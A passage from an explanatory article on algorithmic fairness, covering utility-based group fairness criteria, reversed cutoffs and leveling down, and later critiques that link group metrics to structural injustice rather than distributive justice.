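from being accepted. If this has the same sign for every p between 0 and 1, the best rules always accept the people most likely to succeed. That is the case for statistical parity, which counts acceptance as worth the same to everybody. If the sign changes somewhere between 0 and 1, so that acceptance helps some people and harms others, accepting the least likely can be optimal. In the cancer example it changes at 0.5. When claims depend on the decision (J = D), reversed cutoffs can arise as well, as Baumann, Hannák and Heitz had found for predictive parity.

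Wilms and Heitz illustrate this with invented data. Refusal is worth 0 to both sides. Acceptance is worth 1 to the person if Y = 1 and −1 if Y = 0, as with a treatment that saves the sick and harms the healthy. The decision maker gains 1 in the first case but loses only 0.5 in the second, so without a fairness requirement it accepts everyone with p above one third, including people it can expect to harm. The fairness score is the gap between the two groups' average utilities, and lower is better. Wilms and Heitz tested four million combinations of cutoffs, and the best ones switch to a reversed cutoff for group 1 once the gap must be below 0.18.

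The paper describes such rules as cherry-picking and within-group unfairness, but they are also a case of leveling down. One can calculate the average utilities from the distributions in its appendix:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.015 | 0.271 | 0.256 |
| At the switch | 0.067 | 0.250 | 0.183 |
| Gap closed | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0 |

Before the switch, most of the improvement comes from group 0, because the decision maker stops accepting people in that group who would be harmed by acceptance. At the switch, the decision maker accepts everyone in group 1. From then on, group 0 gains 0.003 and group 1 loses 0.180. To close the gap completely, the decision maker refuses everyone in group 1 with p above about 0.73, roughly 29% of the group, and accepts the rest. In the medical interpretation, this means treating the people in group 1 who are least likely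 to be ill and turning away those most likely to need treatment.

It refuses these people first because that lowers the group's average with the smallest loss to the decision maker. If the decision maker refuses someone with p = 1, it loses 1 and the group's total utility falls by 1. If it refuses someone with p = 0.6, it loses 0.4 and the total falls by only 0.2, so it loses twice as much for each unit of reduction.

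Maximin would not require any of this. The decision maker would raise group 0's cutoff from one third to as much as 0.5, which brings that group to its highest possible average of about 0.08, and would leave group 1's cutoff unchanged. The reversed cutoff therefore results from demanding equality, so this example supports the other patterns more strongly than the cancer drug does.

Wilms and Heitz addressed a different question in their test on real data, the Adult Income dataset, where the task is to predict which adults earn more than $50,000 a year. They measured performance by accuracy and fairness by the gap between groups in the rate of positive decisions. They trained a simple model on 5,000 people without group membership as an input, then tried 10,000 pairs of group-specific cutoffs on another 40,222 people. The trade-offs were better than those of an existing algorithm by Suyun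 Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente, which has no access to group membership. Wilms and Heitz chose their best cutoffs on the same people they used for the comparison, which gives their method a slight advantage. They tried only ordinary cutoffs, since reversed ones are never optimal for this fairness score.

Access to group membership doesn't explain the whole difference. At maximum accuracy both groups should have the same cutoff, so knowing group membership doesn't help, but Liu and Vicente's algorithm still did worse because its cutoff was blurred. When the gap had to fall to 0.05, that algorithm produced roughly group-specific cutoffs by itself, presumably by using features correlated with group membership. Wilms and Heitz call this observation anecdotal but expect it to hold for other methods. If it does, a legal ban on using group membership may not prevent different cutoffs for different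 groups. Their method could also help courts judge whether a company could have met its goals with less inequality. Finding the limit of what is possible requires only the distribution of P(Y=1) in each group, not a good prediction for each person.

The theorem doesn't cover equalized odds or sufficiency, because each compares two averages per group and the exchange used in the proof keeps only one of them fixed. The theorem also assumes that everyone in a group has the same utility matrix.

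### Utilities and theories that do not fit

The conclusions of this approach depend on the utility numbers, which Baumann and colleagues admit are difficult to specify. They offer no general method for doing so and say that more realistic utility functions would be even harder to define. Small changes in the numbers can reverse a conclusion. If side effects in the cancer example scored −0.6 instead of −0.8, treatment would help anyone with p above one third. Treating the minority patients with p = 0.4 would then raise the minority's average utility from −0.347 to −0.333, so the step toward statistical parity that harmed the minority before would now benefit it.

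Some theories of justice don't fit the framework. Robert Nozick's entitlement theory judges a distribution by whether people acquired what they have through legitimate means, such as free exchange. A formula that takes only the resulting utilities as input can't account for this, and Baumann and colleagues say it is unclear how any formal fairness criterion could represent it.

The framework also cannot express some criteria based on envy, because it compares different groups under one decision rule. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and coauthors call a system fair if each group prefers its own decisions to those it would have received by presenting itself as another group. Women, for example, would compare their results with those they would have got if the bank had treated them as men. Michael Kim and coauthors similarly compare how the same group fares under different classifiers.

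## The authors' later objection and the paper's reception

Most theories of justice are about what individuals should get, but the 2022 framework applies them to group averages. Three of its four authors later questioned this step. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi call the usual way of linking fairness metrics to distributive justice "too simplistic" and ask how a principle about individuals can become a formula about groups. Rawls is a partial exception because he explained the difference principle in terms of the average prospects of social classes, but most later philosophers left classes out.

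### Justice for individuals, fairness for groups

No real decision system achieves its ideal distribution, so some people always get more or less than they should. If these errors fall more heavily on one group, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi call the result structural injustice. They argue that group metrics test for structural injustice, not for justice itself. They use the term more narrowly than the philosopher Iris Marion Young does. They agree with a critic, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, that a single statistic leaves out power structures and social dynamics, and they warn against treating a good score as proof that a system is fair.

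In their two-step procedure, an evaluator first chooses a theory of justice and checks whether each person gets exactly what it requires. If everyone does, the evaluation ends. If not, the evaluator measures how far the whole distribution is from the ideal, then checks whether the departures are worse for some groups. Under egalitarianism, the variance of utility or the Gini coefficient could measure the distance from the ideal, and a comparison of group averages would test for structural injustice.

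Two examples show why an evaluator needs both steps. In the first, all students deserve a B, but the teacher gives Bs to group 1 and Cs to group 2. If group 2 is small, the Cs barely affect the variance. With 95 students in group 1, 5 in group 2, and a B worth one point more than a C, the variance is about 0.05. The grades could pass as approximately equal, even though the group averages differ by a full grade.

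In the other example, a bank clerk tosses a coin to decide each loan. Equally deserving applicants get opposite results, so the distribution is far from equal. But group membership doesn't affect who gets a loan, so there is no structural injustice. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi leave aside whether tossing a coin is an acceptable procedure.

The two steps can also lead to different choices of system. One option is to choose the most just system among those that pass the group test. Rawls similarly put fair equality of opportunity before the difference principle. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi regard how to balance the two steps as a moral question and don't settle it.

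### Why "individual" cannot simply become "group"

The tempting shortcut is to take a theory of justice, replace "individual" with "group" and replace "utility" with "average utility". Hertweck, Heitz and Loi show that this fails for sufficientarianism. The numbers below are invented to fit their example, in which people need a certain amount, here 10, to survive:

| | 95 members each have | 5 members each have | Average | Share with at least 10 |
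|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10.1 | 0 | 9.6 | 95% |
| Group 2 | 9.9 | 20 | 10.4 | 5% |

Under a rule that requires each group's average to reach 10, group 2 would pass even though almost everyone in it starves, and group 1 would fail.

Maximin over group averages can fail to help the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose 95 members of group 1 have 20 each and the other 5 have nothing, while everyone in group 2 has 15. Group 1 averages 19, so the decision maker must concentrate on group 2 and can ignore the 5 people with nothing.

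For sufficientarianism, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi instead compare the share of each group above the minimum t:

P(U > t | A=0) = P(U > t | A=1)

How far someone falls below the minimum doesn't count. For example, if a patient needs a whole pill to recover, half a pill is no better than none. Having the same share of each group reach the minimum is not enough for justice, since that share might be only 1%. The person-by-person step therefore measures the share of the whole population that reaches the minimum.

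For maximin, the person-by-person step uses the average utility of the worst-off 5% of the population, so that a single outlier doesn't determine the result. The group test could require either that members of each group be equally likely to fall into that 5%, or that the worst-off 5% within each group have the same average utility.

They illustrate this with six hourly wages from 10 to 60. In one distribution the wages alternate between two groups, and in the other a marginalized group gets the three lowest. The lowest wage is 10 in both, so maximin ranks them equally, but the second looks structurally unjust. This case isn't evidence against using group averages, though, because the lower group average is 30 in the first distribution and 20 in the second, so maximin over averages also ranks the first higher.

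The 5% measures suit finely graded utilities, which Hertweck, Heitz and Loi assume. They work badly for the earlier loan example, where 10 of the 100 applicants in group 0 and 15 of the 100 in group 1 default and score −1. The worst-off 5% average −1 in both groups, so comparing them reveals no injustice. Across all 200 applicants, the bank could raise the average of the worst-off 5% above −1 only by having fewer than 10 defaults. It would get the best possible score, 0, by refusing everyone. Scoring applicants by expected utility, based on their chance of repaying, would avoid these problems because a loan likely to be repaid would count as a benefit.

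### Leveling up

The replacement criteria still require equality between groups, so they still allow leveling down. A hospital could equalize the share of patients who reach the minimum by lowering that share in both groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi therefore consider "leveling up", which Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell proposed in 2023. It requires every group to reach a minimum on some measure, such as the rate of positive decisions or the true positive rate.

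This resembles sufficientarianism, but Hertweck, Heitz and Loi interpret it as another way to do the group test, which an evaluator can combine with any theory of justice. A hospital with a sufficientarian aim might have to bring at least 80% of each group up to the minimum utility, so it would pass with 80% of one group and 99% of the other. It should fail if structural injustice means that one group bears more of the departures than another, but pass if it means that some group bears too many of them. They say that people can reasonably disagree about which definition is right.

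### What remains of the 2022 framework

The maximin and sufficientarian formulas of Baumann and colleagues have exactly the form that their coauthors rejected two years later. Suppose, for example, that a bank lends to 70 of a group's 100 applicants, and 30 of the borrowers repay. Under the companion preprint's utility scores, those who repay gain 10 each and the 40 who default lose 5 each. The 30 applicants the bank refuses score 0 if they would all have defaulted. The group's average is then 1, so it meets a minimum of 0 even though the loans harmed 40% of its members.

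Hertweck, Heitz and Loi don't present their argument as a correction of the framework. As examples of maximin over group averages, they cite a paper by Heidari, Loi and coauthors and one by Martinez and coauthors, and their reference list omits the 2022 preprint. They thank Baumann for feedback on several drafts, but he kept the group-average formulas in his 2025 dissertation. Wilms and Heitz cite both papers and still use group averages.

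The standard metrics are still linked to egalitarianism, because egalitarianism is the one case where the shortcut gives the formula that Hertweck, Heitz and Loi propose. The derivations of statistical parity and the other criteria therefore still hold, but they support a weaker conclusion. A bank that satisfies statistical parity has passed one test for structural injustice, but it has not shown that its loans are justly distributed. Kuppler and colleagues said that statistical parity does not address the inequality between the people a bank approves and those it refuses. That inequality is now assessed in the person-by-person step.

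The new sufficientarian criterion also fits the old framework if the scores are changed. An evaluator can replace each number in the utility matrix with 1 if it reaches the minimum and 0 if it doesn't, so that a group's average score is the share of its members who reach the minimum. If the minimum in the loan example is 0, everyone reaches it except borrowers who default, so the shares are 90% in group 0 and 85% in group 1. The theorem of Wilms and Heitz holds for any utility matrix, so it covers this criterion too. Maximin is harder to fit into the framework, because no such change of scores turns a group's average into the average of its worst-off 5%.

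Hertweck, Heitz and Loi use almost the same condition as the sufficientarian formula they reject. When they combine leveling up with an egalitarian theory of justice, they require every group's average utility to exceed a minimum. They therefore object to the formula as a statement of sufficientarian justice, but not as a test for structural injustice under a different theory. They leave prioritarianism to future work, but the 2022 version of it has a similar problem, since it gives extra weight to the worse-off group and no extra weight to badly-off people in the other group.

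### Objections to any comparison of averages

The egalitarian criterion has a weakness much like the one that Hertweck, Heitz and Loi found in the other criteria. If everyone in group 0 has a utility of 1, while half of group 1 has 0 and the other half has 2, both groups average 1, but only members of group 1 get more or less than an equal share. If structural injustice means that departures from the ideal fall more heavily on one group, comparing averages does not detect it here. The person-by-person step would detect inequality, but it would not show that all of it is within group 1. An evaluator could find that out by comparing the variance within each group.

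Comparing averages also can't show what caused a gap. Baumann and colleagues reply that they require a causal link between group and outcome. But they accept a weak link, which doesn't show that group membership produced a particular gap. When the clerk decides by coin flip, the approval rates of two groups of 20 applicants each differ by at least 20 percentage points about 27% of the time. A significance test can account for chance, but not for other causes that differ between the groups.

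Equal averages don't rule out discrimination either. If the women who apply to a bank for loans are more likely to repay than the men, a bias against women could make the approval rates equal, and statistical parity would then hold only because the bank discriminates.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi specify the causes in their examples: the teacher is biased, the coin ignores group membership, and unequal opportunities explain the wages. An auditor usually doesn't know the causes. Hertweck and her coauthors claim only that a notable gap between averages is a hint of structural injustice, which seems right as long as nobody treats the gap as proof.

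Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, build causation into the definition of fairness. They imagine a world in which protected attributes, such as ethnicity, have no causal effects. In their example, ethnicity affects a defendant's education and place of residence, which in turn affect the chance of reoffending. A society that takes responsibility for these effects would want courts to use the chance the defendant would have in the imagined world. Treatment must then depend only on each person's merit for the task, so the standard applies to individuals and avoids the problem of differences hidden within groups. Applying it requires estimating what each person would have been like in the imagined world, and Bothmann and colleagues concede that causal questions are hard to answer from observational data. They cite Loi and Heitz on calibration, but not the 2022 preprint.

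Judging one decision system at a time creates another difficulty, which better measures would not remove. Suppose two banks serve the same two groups. Each bank can give both groups an average of 2, or give one group 6 and the other 1, with a different group getting the 6 at each bank. Under both maximin and egalitarianism, each bank should choose the equal option, which gives each group a total of 4. If both banks chose the unequal option, each group would get 7.

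### Use and criticism by others

The framework has attracted little discussion beyond Heitz and his colleagues, who produced most of the work that builds on it. No paper written entirely by outsiders seems to apply it in detail or argue against it. One reason may be that the full preprint never appeared in a journal or conference proceedings.

The clearest case of wider use is a collaboration between Heitz and three researchers at Saarland University. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) cite the preprint to support judging fairness by people's actual utility rather than by error rates. They add a "social planner" to the decision maker and the decision subjects. The planner scores a decision rule by the gap between the groups' average utilities or, under maximin, by the lower average. The parties look at the available trade-offs before choosing a rule, instead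 of fixing a fairness requirement in advance.

Gupta and colleagues measured utilities directly on the German credit data and found that rules optimizing accuracy and equality of opportunity were often poor choices. The bank's utility also depended heavily on the principle of justice. With separate cutoffs for each group, the bank could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under maximin, but less than 75% if it closed the gap between the groups completely. These figures are not strictly comparable, because maximin has no point at which unfairness is zero.

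Gupta and colleagues also tried random rules, in which the probability of approval rises gradually with the predicted chance of repayment instead of jumping at a cutoff. In one test on the German data, they assumed that women gain more than men from a repaid loan, an assumption the 2022 framework allows. They scored each type of rule on the range of good trade-offs it offered. Randomness raised the score from 0.47 to 0.52 for rules that treat both groups alike and from 0.92 to 0.97 for rules that differ by group.

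The gain for group-specific rules seems to conflict with Wilms and Heitz's theorem, presented at the same conference, that the best rules of this kind are not random. This is probably because Gupta and colleagues compared random rules only with ordinary cutoffs, while the theorem also allows reversed ones. Where a reversed cutoff is best, a random rule might still beat every ordinary cutoff. Gupta and colleagues don't cite the 2024 objection, but they list their reliance on group utilities as a limitation and suggest measures of fairness between individuals as future work.

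*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) extends the account of statistical parity that Hertweck, Heitz and Loi published in 2021 to include the utility of predicted outcomes. It came out four months before the preprint in which Baumann and his coauthors introduced the utility matrix, so researchers outside the group were already shifting their attention from decisions to their effects.

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) works out which metrics a single account of distributive justice supports. It recommends measures of parity, typically equal rates of positive decisions among comparable people, along with an estimate of the difference in absolute welfare. When fairness conflicts with accuracy, it recommends the choice that most benefits the worst-off, including poor people outside the usual protected groups. The 2022 framework lets its users choose the principle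 of justice, so it gives less guidance but can accommodate more moral views.

Some work opposes deriving fairness from justice at all. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (Cangiotti and Loi, 2022), co-written by one of the preprint's authors, appeared three months before the preprint and summarized a mathematical proof of the claim in its title. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separated procedural fairness from distributive justice and argued that a single formal criterion is enough for procedural fairness. If Hinsch is right, the choice between equality, maximin and a guaranteed minimum matters for whether a bank's loans are justly distributed, but not for whether its procedure discriminates.
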